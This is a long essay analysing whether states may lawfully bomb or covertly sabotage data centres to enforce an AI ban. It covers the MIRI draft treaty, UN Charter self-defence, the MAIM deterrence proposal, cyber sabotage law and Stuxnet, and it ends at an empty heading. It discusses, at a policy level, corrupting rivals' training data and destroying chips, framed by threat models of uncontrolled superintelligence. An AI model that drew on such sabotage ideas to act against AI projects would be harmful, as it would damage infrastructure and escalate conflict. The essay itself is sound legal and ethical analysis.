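A worldwide ban on superintelligence would have to cover countries that don't want to join it. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in *Time*, responded to an open letter that had just asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. It argued that the halt had to be indefinite and had to bind governments and armies too. If intelligence agencies found "a country outside the agreement" building a large cluster of chips, Yudkowsky wrote, states should be willing to destroy the "rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear a war over it less than a breach of the ban. He also wrote that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange.

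Yudkowsky says the magazine gave him one day to write the article, and he has often had to explain it since. He used "nuclear exchange" to mean that the other country might retaliate with nuclear weapons, and he wants to keep the taboo on using them first. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he applies the policy to North Korea, which may have about 50 nuclear bombs. If North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he would have diplomats explain that it was terrifying the United States and China, and that they would destroy the building with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. He doubts that North Korea would answer with a nuclear strike, but thinks the allies should go ahead despite the risk. He wants the threat spelled out because wars often start when a government fails to see what will provoke one. He thinks Hitler misread British warnings over Poland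 in 1939, and Saddam Hussein made a similar mistake before invading Kuwait in 1990.

A country that gets such a warning knows how to avoid the strike, which satisfies Yudkowsky's demand that force be predictable, but a clear threat can still be unlawful. A critic who replied to *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* objected that attacking countries whether or not they had signed goes "considerably beyond" an enforceable treaty. Yudkowsky has conceded that most international agreements bind only their signatories, and that it would be extraordinary for an alliance to announce strikes on anyone else. Since his case depends on the force being lawful, he needs some law that would permit the strike.

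### How the MIRI draft would work

The MIRI draft sets out the idea in fifteen treaty articles. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the coalition and could act only when its members agreed. A Coalition Technical Body would keep records, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. Its Director-General could change a limit at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

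The limits on training depend on the number of operations:

| Training run | What members must do |
|---|---|
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Prevent it |
| Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Report it beforehand and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Nothing |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Prevent it |

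Each member would have to find every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and move it to a declared site within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations, so a hobbyist could hardly reach the monitored range by accident. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms.

Article I bars every non-party, "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth", from owning or operating chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Scher and colleagues explain in a footnote why they want more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) achieved. The NPT probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without signing it, and North Korea signed, left and acquired them too. They consider a single superintelligence outside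 their treaty to be about as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange.

### One warehouse, two countries

Suppose satellite images show a warehouse giving off unusual heat, and a former employee tells the coalition that it holds 2,000 undeclared H100s. If the warehouse is in a member state, the case would go like this:

1. Another member notifies the host government, the Director-General and the Council of its concern. The host must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
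2. If the explanation is unconvincing, the complaining member can ask the Council for a challenge inspection. The United States and China must both agree to it.
3. The host must open the warehouse within 24 hours of the Council's call. In the meantime, officials from a member state may watch it and search the people and vehicles that leave. Both the host and the complaining member must approve the inspectors.
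4. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the host give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

Under Article II, the coalition assumes that any unauthorised development beyond the limits is aimed at superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove what the owners intended.

Article XII covers Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on hardware. They require credible evidence, and they must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, the acting state must first try other approaches, such as trade sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the United Nations (UN) Security Council. As soon as security permits, the state must publish a statement of what it is attacking and what would make it stop. It may not use the threat as a pretext to seize territory or overthrow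 a government, and it must stop once the coalition verifies that the threat is gone.

These restrictions are serious on paper, and ordinary arms-control treaties don't spell out the use of force. But any member may strike on its own judgement of the evidence, with or without a recommendation, and the Council reviews the action only afterwards. Because the Council decides by consensus, it could not find a strike by the United States or China unnecessary unless the country that carried it out agreed.

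The procedure is fast by diplomatic standards, but a training run can be faster. At half their rated speed, 2,000 H100s would pass 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about twelve days, and 10,000 would in less than two and a half, well before the host's explanation was due. The Council can skip the first step and call an inspection based on intelligence alone. The remaining delay is then the 24 hours for access plus however long the United States and China take to agree.

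If the warehouse were across the border, in a country that never signed, that country's government would have no duty to admit inspectors, although the Council could ask it for information. Because the dispute procedure is for members, the government would have no right to a notice or to five days to explain itself, and it couldn't use the procedure to complain afterwards that a strike was a mistake. Article XII would still apply to it in full, so it would face the same missiles as a member, but with fewer safeguards and under limits it had no part in setting.

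A member may withdraw from the treaty on twelve months' notice, but during that year it must remove or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After it leaves, it can still face Protective Actions, like any other non-party.

### What a signature changes

Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets out the basic rule that a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a non-party without its consent. Under Article 35, a non-party takes on an obligation only if it expressly accepts that obligation in writing.

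Consent matters for the first warehouse, because governments can lawfully invite foreign forces onto their territory, and a state that ratified the MIRI draft would have agreed in advance that others might act against an illegal data centre there. How far such advance consent goes is uncertain. The 1960 Treaty of Guarantee, for example, reserved to Britain, Greece and Turkey a right to "take action" to restore Cyprus's constitutional order, and Turkey relied on it when it invaded in 1974 after a coup backed by Greece. Cyprus argued that the phrase could not cover military force, since the UN Charter prohibits it and, under Article 103, Charter obligations prevail over those in other treaties.

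The United States and China can promise each other not to treat a strike as aggression, but they can't make that promise on behalf of a country that never signed the treaty. Nor can they stop a strike on that country from being an act of war. When Iran bombarded the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, its targets included data centres. Lawyers writing in Just Security had no doubt that the bombardment began an international armed conflict between Iran and those two states, regardless of whether Iran was entitled to attack.

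A country that never signed a treaty may have duties from other sources. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states already have an international obligation to regulate AI, based partly on the right to life. A treaty's rules can also become customary law if enough states follow them because they believe the law requires it. If either argument succeeded, the country with the second warehouse would be breaking the law without having signed anything, but that would not entitle anyone to bomb it. Under the International Law Commission's widely cited articles on state responsibility, states may respond to a breach with countermeasures, such as suspending their own obligations to the offender, but countermeasures may not involve force.

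The coalition could still lawfully refuse to sell chips or chip-making machines to any state that stayed out, since no country has a general right to buy American chips. That might be enough against a country that can't make its own advanced chips, which is nearly every country. The hard case is a state that already has the hardware or has a protector willing to supply it.

### Is a training run an attack?

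Article XII of the treaty appeals to self-defence under the UN Charter, which suggests the drafters saw that the treaty can't by itself authorise a strike on a country that hasn't signed it. Article 2(4) of the Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. Article 51 preserves their right to defend themselves, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs", which on a strict reading means the attack must already have begun.

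Many governments and lawyers accept a somewhat wider right of self-defence, which they trace to the burning of the steamboat *Caroline* in 1837. The boat had been carrying supplies across the Niagara River to rebels against British rule in Canada. British forces crossed to the American side and set it on fire, and an American died in the raid. The US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later insisted that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that its forces had done nothing excessive. Britain accepted the standard and claimed to have met it.

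Grimal and Pollard (2023) distinguish anticipatory self-defence, against an imminent attack, from pre-emptive force, against a grave threat that is not yet imminent. Pre-emptive force is much harder to defend in law. They argue, in a proposal they admit is provocative, that military AI could make some pre-emptive acts count as anticipatory by helping states judge necessity and last resort. The MIRI draft, however, openly calls for "pre-emptive actions". In 2004 a panel of senior statesmen appointed by the UN secretary-general treated the closest nuclear case, a hostile state acquiring the ability to make a bomb, as a threat that was not imminent. The panel said a state with good evidence should take the matter to the Security Council.

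Advocates of a strike can reply that waiting makes sense only if a later defence is possible. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed in 2012 that imminence should also depend on how likely and how large an attack is, and on whether there will be another chance to stop it. His proposal concerned terrorist attacks, and the American, British and Australian governments have adopted versions of it. If a training run will end on Friday and the resulting system will be beyond anyone's control by Saturday, then Friday is the last opportunity to use force, even if the deaths it causes come months later.

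The argument is good if the supposition is true, but the MIRI draft makes the supposition hard to establish. Scher and colleagues set the limit at 10<sup>24</sup> operations because they expect systems trained below it to be safe, with some margin. Companies had already trained dozens of models above the limit by mid-2025, and none of them caused the disaster the treaty is meant to prevent. A cautious limit is a sensible way to avoid disaster, but breaking it is weak evidence of an imminent attack, since most of the runs that did so would probably be harmless. The coalition would need evidence about this particular run, and the drafters say that nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before it is trained. The presumption in Article II fills that gap for members, who agreed to it, but a non-party has not.

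Another difficulty is that the law of self-defence was not written for accidents, and nobody in the warehouse is planning an attack. The engineers expect to survive, and their government wants a useful machine. Their project is more like a reactor with a faulty cooling system than an army at the border.

International law has a separate plea of necessity for dangers of that kind. In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall and began spilling oil. After other measures failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. The ship flew the Liberian flag and lay outside British waters, but no government protested. In a 1997 case about dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice held that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable, but it rejected Hungary's plea because the dangers Hungary feared were too uncertain. A plea based on a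 10% chance of extinction would face the same difficulty.

Unlike an abandoned ship, a data centre also stands on another state's soil and usually has people inside. Necessity can't excuse breaking a rule so fundamental that no state may set it aside, and the ban on aggression is the standard example. Human rights law imposes a further limit. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, lethal force outside war is typically compatible with the right to life only when it prevents an imminent threat to human life. Calling the strike an act of necessity would therefore not remove the problem of imminence.

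An airstrike is plainly a use of force, but some other Protective Actions might fall outside these rules. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* concludes that most cyber operations, even disruptive ones, probably fall short of a use of force, though other legal restraints still apply to them.

### The Security Council

The Security Council could lawfully authorize force against the second warehouse. Under Chapter VII of the Charter, it may identify a threat to the peace and order a response, including military action. The threat need not be an attack. In 2014 the Council found that the Ebola epidemic in West Africa was a threat to international peace and security. It could presumably make the same finding about an uncontrolled training run.

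The Council can also make rules that bind all states. In early 2004 it became public that the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan had sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. That April the Council passed Resolution 1540, which obliges all states to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. India, Israel and Pakistan had to comply although none of them had joined the NPT. Every UN member has agreed, in Article 25 of the Charter, to carry out the Council's decisions, so even a state that opposed the new rule had consented to the body that made it.

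A resolution modelled on Resolution 1540 could require every state to forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and to register large clusters of chips. This would deal with the problem of non-parties much better than a treaty would. It would not by itself permit an airstrike, because Resolution 1540 does not authorise force against a state that ignores it. Pakistan, then a temporary member of the Council, was among the countries that insisted on this before the vote. The Council would have to authorise force separately, as it did in 1990 when it allowed states to use "all necessary means" to drive Iraq out of Kuwait.

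Any such resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. The MIRI draft assumes that two of these five support the treaty. Its critics may underrate how much that would change, since the Council's deadlocks usually reflect disputes between the United States and either China or Russia. If countries feared superintelligence enough to agree to the treaty, that fear might well secure the votes for a resolution too.

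But the site might be in Russia, which would veto a strike on itself. Yudkowsky has said that he would want the other powers to act even then. The United States could also veto action against itself. After American forces raided Caracas in January 2026 and captured Venezuela's president, the Council met in emergency session, but nobody proposed a resolution. In *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* (2026), published by the Center for International Policy, the lawyer Davit Khachatryan attributes this to the American veto. The Council would therefore be more likely to authorise force against a weak state without a powerful ally than against the states best able to build superintelligence.

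Even if the Council were willing to act, it has no army. Under the Charter, members were supposed to sign agreements putting forces at its disposal, but *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) notes that none exists. In practice the Council would authorize whichever states were prepared to act, most likely the same two that lead the coalition. Its authorization would add a decision by governments other than the attackers'.

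The MIRI draft doesn't require Security Council approval. It lists an appeal to the Council alongside visa bans as something to try before acting, and nothing in Article XII obliges a member to stop if the Council refuses. Requiring approval would make strikes on non-parties lawful, but it would also let any of the Council's five permanent members veto them. Advocates who think any superintelligence means death are unlikely to accept that.

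### What past strikes support

India, Israel and Pakistan stayed outside the NPT and built nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan suffered sanctions and a Security Council condemnation after their tests in 1998, but no country attacked any of the three for refusing to sign. Ten years later the main exporters of nuclear technology made an exception to allow nuclear trade with India. Opponents of strikes can fairly say that a state has never lost the protection of the UN Charter by declining a treaty. Scher and colleagues conclude from the same history that a treaty not backed by force fails to stop some states. They don't think the world would survive the first superintelligence, though it has so far survived the additional nuclear powers.

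Yudkowsky cites as a precedent Israel's air strike of 7 June 1981, which destroyed Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor near Baghdad. He argues that Iraq might otherwise have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait nine years later. Israel said it had acted in self-defence, but within two weeks the Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 487, with the United States voting in favour, which strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter. Israel had not joined the NPT, while Iraq had joined and accepted its inspections. This is roughly the reverse of the case Yudkowsky needs, in which members of a treaty use force against a country outside it.

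The raid may not even have worked. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued from Iraqi sources that Saddam Hussein's nuclear effort had been slow and unfocused, and that the attack led him to start a larger, secret weapons programme. But states evidently tolerate some strikes that they would not call lawful. The condemnation did Israel little harm, and when its aircraft destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, hardly any government objected.

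In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that military force "may be required" against a state determined to go ahead despite a ban. They cite the June 2025 US strikes on Iran, which aimed to disrupt its ability to make nuclear weapons, as precedent for this sort of treaty and enforcement.

The strikes on Iran are a precedent for using force against a dangerous technology, but a poor one for enforcing a treaty. Iran was a party to the NPT, and the day before Israel began the bombing, the International Atomic Energy Agency's board had found it in breach of its inspection agreement. But the NPT doesn't let members punish such a breach with force, and the agency's statute provides for a report to the Security Council. The United States therefore told the Council that it had acted in collective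 self-defence of Israel. Israel maintained that it was already in an armed conflict with Iran and had to act before it was too late.

Critics answer that Iran had no nuclear weapon, so it was not about to attack with one. Khachatryan argues this about the much larger American and Israeli campaign that began on 28 February 2026, two days after a round of nuclear talks in Geneva, and he sees the June strikes as part of the same pattern. He writes that the Security Council had not authorised force and that Iran was not attacking either country at the time. The US director of national intelligence had testified in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Khachatryan considers the illegality beyond dispute, which overstates the agreement among governments. Australia's prime minister backed the 2026 strikes as a way to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. France, Germany and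 Britain called on Iran to negotiate and avoided saying whether the attack was lawful.

Allied support of this kind might gradually loosen the law, which could help a future coalition against superintelligence. Khachatryan warns that the logic has no limit, because it would let any powerful state attack, on its own assessment alone, a neighbour that might one day become dangerous. A government that feared losing an AI race could use the same argument to justify bombing the leading country's laboratories, even if they complied with every treaty in force.

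The two campaigns are also relevant to Article XII's ban on regime change. In June 2025 the United States bombed three nuclear sites and stopped. Eight months later the United States and Israel attacked Iran, killing its supreme leader, and President Trump named regime change as a goal. Khachatryan adds that a strike on a girls' school reportedly killed nearly a hundred children. A written limit might have restrained the second campaign, but there is little reason to expect that from a treaty that lets each attacker judge whether its own use of force is necessary.

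### Unlawful but justified

A reader who replied to *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* on the Effective Altruism Forum called the Osirak strike both unlawful and the right decision. Many people think the same of the intervention in Kosovo. An advocate of striking the second warehouse could accept everything said so far about the Charter and still argue that no sane government would let its people die to respect Article 2(4).

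Existing law gives some weight to a threat to a state's survival. In 1996 the International Court of Justice considered whether a state could ever lawfully use nuclear weapons, and by the narrowest possible margin it declined to rule that their use would be unlawful when the state's survival was at stake. But the judges were discussing the means a state may use in self-defence, and a state could claim self-defence only if the warehouse counted as an attack.

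The reply is coherent as a moral claim, but it creates a problem for Yudkowsky in particular, because he wants force that "has the shape of law". A coalition that bombs a country that has attacked no one, without that country's consent or a Security Council vote, has decided for itself how great the danger is and acted on its own judgment. Locke's objection to people judging their own cases applies to governments as well, and he thought that rulers were still in the state of nature towards one another.

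The coalition does have advantages over the woman with the sledgehammer. It could stop the project and keep others from restarting it, so the futility argument is much weaker against it. It would also have intelligence services, have had several governments examine the evidence, and have given a public warning. These are reasons to trust its judgement more than hers, but they don't give it authority over a country that never accepted that judgement. A rival coalition convinced that the ban itself was killing people could claim most of the same advantages.

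The Effective Altruism Forum reader who approved of the Osirak strike still opposed writing such strikes into a treaty. This reader noted that governments sometimes used force to stop proliferation during the Cold War, but never signed a treaty to bomb anyone they thought had a reactor. A rare violation that other states condemn leaves the general rule in place, whereas a treaty that authorises violations in advance replaces that rule with one that others can copy. Yudkowsky would answer that an unannounced exception is more dangerous, because a country that doesn't know about it can't avoid triggering it. Both dangers are real, and a coalition that kept the exception out of its treaty would still have to decide how plainly to warn North Korea.

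If the coalition did strike, it could at least let someone outside it judge the strike. Article 51 of the UN Charter already requires states to report acts of self-defence to the Security Council immediately. The coalition could also publish its evidence, accept the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction over the case, and promise compensation if the warehouse turned out to hold something harmless. The MIRI draft calls for a public statement but leaves the judgment to the treaty's own Executive Council.

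## Can secret sabotage by a state ever be acceptable?

A government that bombs a foreign data centre has to explain itself afterwards. It could instead secretly corrupt the centre's software, so that the training run fails and the engineers blame a bug. Nobody dies, and the government can deny involvement. This is covert action, a state operation abroad designed to keep the state's role hidden or deniable.

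Covert action by a state is harder to judge than an open military strike or an attack by a private individual. The officials who order it hold public office, so they have a better claim to authority than a private saboteur. But citizens can't tell whether their government acted well, and the truth can take decades to come out. In 1916, while the United States was still neutral in the First World War, German agents blew up a munitions depot in New York harbour. A claims commission did not hold Germany responsible until 1939.

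### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace between AI powers. Hendrycks directs the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argued that if a rival came close to superintelligence, other governments would have a strong reason to wreck its project before it finished. The rival might use the system to invent weapons that overcame even a nuclear deterrent, or it might lose control of the system, which would put everyone in danger.

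Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that governments are able to sabotage a rival's AI project. The leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to bury easily, and most laboratories have lax security. A state that expects sabotage should therefore hesitate to bid for dominance. The proposal is called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, but it threatens to stop a project before it succeeds rather than to retaliate after an attack. States would begin with small covert acts and, if the rival persisted, escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities.

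As Wildeford and Delaney complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, it isn't obvious whether the mutual sabotage proposal is a prediction or a recommendation. A reader who defended the proposal in a comment on their article thought it was both. On this reading, states can already cripple each other's AI projects and have reason to, and they should also keep those projects vulnerable. The recommendation needs a moral and legal defence that the prediction doesn't.

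MAIM differs from treaty enforcement mainly in who sets the rule. Under the MIRI draft treaty, members would agree in advance on a limit and on the conditions for using force. Scher and colleagues wrote down those conditions partly to guard against misuse. In its simplest form MAIM needs no treaty, so each government would decide for itself when a rival had gone too far. The sabotage could also stay anonymous. Hendrycks and Khoja think the risk of losing a project deters a state even if it can't tell who would be responsible. They see the arrangement as a route to a treaty, since wary rivals are unlikely to accept a halt that nobody can enforce.

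### Would the threat work?

Most published criticism is about whether MAIM would work. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI advances in small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney doubt that any single step would clearly call for a response. Hendrycks's main example of a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems does AI research without human help. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), objects that this is close to the last point at which anyone could react, and that foreign spies would struggle to detect it in advance. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also makes the difficulty of detection its central objection.

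The proposal's answer is that threats would give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish what it could detect only through those inspections.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between a recursion and superintelligence. They add that a vague red line can still deter. American generals have never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. The law also relies on vague words such as "reasonable". The comparison with law is weaker than it looks, because a court decides what "reasonable" means, while under MAIM the government that feels threatened decides whether its own fears are justified.

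Abecassis also expects sabotage to delay projects without stopping them, because developers keep earlier versions of a model and can return to them. In the few war games he describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other, and AI development slowed but continued. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a rival that won't stop, because the rival must spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. This is a fair point, but diverting a rival's money is a much smaller benefit than the term "mutual assured" malfunction suggests.

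The most serious worry is that sabotage could start a war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recalls that he and two colleagues at the research organisation RAND had warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja say that this danger comes from the race itself. They think that without an understood ladder of responses, a state that feared defeat might skip small acts of sabotage and go straight to war.

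Mazarr proposes that the United States and China publicly promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each disperse and harden its own so that an attack would achieve little. This is nearly the opposite of MAIM, under which a hardened project is a possible sign of a bid for dominance. The disagreement comes largely from different forecasts. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment gives one country absolute power. If he is wrong, and AI that improves itself could turn a lead of months into total superiority, a promise not to interfere would be much harder to keep.

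Critics at RAND also object on moral grounds that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance is the coercive act, that others could consider it an act of war, and that sabotage in response is self-defence.

### When is sabotage unlawful?

International law gives that answer little support. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen considered cyber sabotage of Chinese AI. They concluded that China's development of AI is "extremely unlikely" to count as an actual or imminent armed attack on the United States, so the United States could not claim self-defence. They then asked whether some sabotage might be lawful without that claim.

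Sabotage that amounts to force falls under the UN Charter's rules, just as an airstrike does. Schmitt and Pakkam (2024), in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*, collected governments' public positions and found that every state to address the question looks at a cyber operation's consequences and accepts that serious harm to people or extensive damage to objects can make it a use of force. Israel gives the example of hacking a railway to make trains collide. For less obvious cases, many states compare the operation's "scale and effects" with those of conventional attacks.

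A program that physically destroyed thousands of chips would probably count as force under this test. Corn and Jensen think corrupting the data used to train a model probably would not. An operation that erased a very expensive training run but left the machines intact falls between these two cases. France says an operation can be force without physical damage, depending on factors such as its origin, its effects and the nature of the target. The Netherlands and Denmark don't rule out that severe economic damage might be enough, and Norway thinks it may be. Schmitt and Pakkam find no agreed method for weighing these factors.

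Even sabotage that falls short of force must respect the rule against intervention. This rule forbids a state from coercing another over matters the other is entitled to decide for itself, known in law as its *domaine réservé*. Research policy is presumably one of these matters, so the harder question is whether the sabotage is coercive. According to Corn and Jensen, that depends on the intended outcome. Corrupting data may be coercive if the United States means to dictate what China does or to deprive it of a protected prerogative.

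The rule against coercion may apply more clearly to MAIM's open threats than to secret sabotage. If Chinese engineers think they have an ordinary bug, arguably nobody has put pressure on their government, though some lawyers say that overriding a state's choice is coercive whether or not the state notices. An open threat to wreck a data centre unless research stops is coercion in the ordinary sense of the word, and MAIM only works if the rival hears the threat.

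Corn and Jensen conclude that carefully designed operations could fall outside both rules and break no others. They reason that sabotage resembles espionage, which no general rule of international law prohibits as such. They say they are not recommending such operations.

Their conclusion depends on how one understands sovereignty. Corn and Robert Taylor argued in 2017 that sovereignty is a principle behind other rules and doesn't itself forbid cyber operations. The British government has taken a similar position since 2018. But an international group of experts held in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) that a state breaks the law if it damages or disables systems on another's territory, even without force or coercion. France goes further and says that merely penetrating French systems without permission may violate its sovereignty. The African Union's members adopted a common position in 2024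 that condemns unauthorised access in similar terms. Under any of the last three positions, secretly corrupting a model's data would very likely be unlawful.

Opinion may be moving towards the stricter view. States that treat training data and models as national security assets gain a strong reason to want legal protection they have historically resisted, as an article in Lawfare observes. By January 2026, more than 50 countries had begun projects to build AI free from foreign control. A government that wants the right to corrupt its rivals' data would have to accept that its rivals could also corrupt its own.

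### Countermeasures and necessity

A state that breaks one of these rules may still have an excuse. One excuse is that the act was a countermeasure, which must respond to another state's earlier wrong without using force. Its purpose must be to make that state comply with its obligations. It must be proportionate to the injury and end once that state complies, and as far as possible it should leave both states able to return to normal.

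If a member of a treaty like the MIRI draft ran a forbidden training run, temporarily interfering with the run might be a lawful response by another member to that breach. MAIM assumes rivals with no such treaty. Corn and Jensen find that in most cases China's research is not an unlawful intervention against the United States, so the United States would have no obvious breach to respond to. An advocate of sabotage could argue that China had breached the duty not to let its territory be used to harm other states. The International Court of Justice applied that duty in 1949, after mines in Albanian waters damaged British warships. But governments have not agreed that a risky training run breaches it.

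Secrecy also makes sabotage harder to justify as a countermeasure. Before taking countermeasures, a state must ask the wrongdoer to comply and, unless the matter is urgent, give notice and offer to negotiate. Britain maintains that secret cyber operations don't always require advance notice, since a warning would let the target protect itself. That makes tactical sense, but the target can hardly start complying in response to an operation it doesn't know about.

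The other excuse is necessity, which Article 25 of the International Law Commission's articles allows only under strict conditions. Unlike a countermeasure, necessity doesn't require the target to have done wrong first. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously damage an essential interest of the target or of the international community as a whole. A state also can't rely on necessity if it helped create the peril.

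Sabotage has an advantage over an airstrike here, because spoiling a training run wastes money and time, while bombing a building may kill people. But sabotage is hard to defend as "the only way" when the two governments could still negotiate, and imminence is as hard to show as it was for the missile. The rule against pleading necessity over a peril the state helped create is especially awkward for the United States and China, the states best able to carry out the sabotage. Either would be claiming that the other's pursuit of superintelligence had left it no choice, while its own companies pursued the same goal. A small country with no leading AI company could plead necessity more credibly, though it might still owe compensation.

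A state offers either excuse after someone accuses it of sabotage. A government that denies the sabotage never offers an excuse, so no court or foreign ministry can reject it.

### What Congress learns

Someone within the state may still be able to check a secret decision to commit sabotage. In the United States, the president must sign a written "finding" that a covert action supports an identifiable foreign policy objective and is important to national security. If there is no time to write one first, the president has 48 hours to put it in writing. The finding can't approve an operation that has already happened, and it can't authorise anything that violates the Constitution or an American statute. That prohibition doesn't mention treaties or international law.

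The president must normally inform both congressional intelligence committees before the operation begins. In extraordinary circumstances the president may tell only eight members: the party leaders in each chamber and the senior member of each party on the two committees. The president can also delay notice, but must then tell Congress "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. The Reagan administration used similar wording in the earlier law to hide its arms sales to Iran from Congress for months, until a Lebanese magazine revealed them in November 1986, and Congress tightened the rules in 1991.

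These rules are valuable because an elected person takes responsibility in writing, opponents in the other party usually find out, and the record survives for later investigators. Members of Congress can object privately or try to cut off the money, but they can't veto the operation or ask voters what they think of it. No judge reviews the finding, and nobody speaks for the people whose project the operation will wreck.

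Legislators who are briefed in secret may also not understand what they hear. In 2003, after a secret briefing on a surveillance programme, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not evaluate it without consulting staff or lawyers. A senator deciding whether a Chinese training run endangered the world would need technical advice even more than Rockefeller did.

Some sabotage would fall outside these rules. A 2018 law treats secret military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activity, which does not require a finding. The Pentagon reports sensitive operations of this kind to the defence committees within 48 hours, too late for them to prevent the damage.

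### The publicity test

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it couldn't be made public. He reasoned that if announcing a plan would make everyone resist it, the plan must threaten everyone with injustice. Rawls adopted a version of this condition in *A Theory of Justice*, where people choose principles on the understanding that everyone will know them.

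The test applies to principles, so it doesn't require officials to disclose everything they do. Drivers know that the police use unmarked cars, and most accept it, even though they can't tell which cars those are.

In "Democratic Secrecy" (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that democracies face a dilemma, because citizens can't judge a policy they don't know about, but some policies fail if citizens know about them. Revealing a secret later helps only partly, since by then it may be too late to change anything. Thompson argued that a government may keep a secret if the decision to keep such secrets was made openly. Citizens or their accountable representatives must be able to debate what kinds of things officials may hide, and why.

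Secret sabotage could in principle pass this version of the test. A legislature might openly authorise it against certain projects, ban operations likely to injure anyone, and order the government to publish the evidence after five years. Each operation would stay secret while it was under way. However, people in the target country would have no say in that decision, and they would suffer most of the harm.

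### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, the best-known case of cyber sabotage, shows how much the answer depends on how the principle is stated. In June 2010 a security company in Belarus identified the computer worm, which had damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Outside analysts estimated that it had destroyed about a thousand. In 2012 David Sanger of *The New York Times* reported that the United States and Israel had built it, under a programme that George W. Bush began and Barack Obama expanded. Neither government has officially admitted this.

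Stuxnet probably met the United States' own standard for a use of force. In September 2012 the State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, said that a cyberattack that does the same physical damage as a bomb should count as force, according to Schmitt and Pakkam. Yet Corn and Jensen note that no state has claimed that Stuxnet was a use of force. Governments may have stayed silent because they quietly approved, or because they wanted to keep the same option for themselves.

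No government could comfortably announce that it will secretly break any foreign machine it fears. American officials would be outraged if China applied that principle to an American power station. But many governments could have publicly defended a narrower principle, that a state may use non-lethal means to slow a nuclear programme that defies a Security Council order. Iran's programme met that condition, because the Council had ordered Iran to suspend enrichment in 2006 and Iran had refused. Those governments might still have objected to the way the Stuxnet worm spread to computers in other countries.

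Thompson's version gives a less favourable result. Congress had openly approved covert action in general, so Americans knew that their president could order sabotage abroad. But they had held no comparable debate about destroying industrial equipment with computer code, a new kind of weapon that other countries could copy. They learned of the attack because the worm escaped and a reporter investigated. The government looked for the source of the leak, and in 2016 General James Cartwright, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI about his contacts with reporters. Obama pardoned him the following January.

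Stuxnet is an imperfect model for AI because the situation was much clearer. Iran was violating a public order about a technology that inspectors knew how to recognise, and no such order covers AI. The worm also achieved less than its fame suggests. It damaged about 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit, according to MIRI's essay, and Iran went on enriching uranium.

### Announcing the threat

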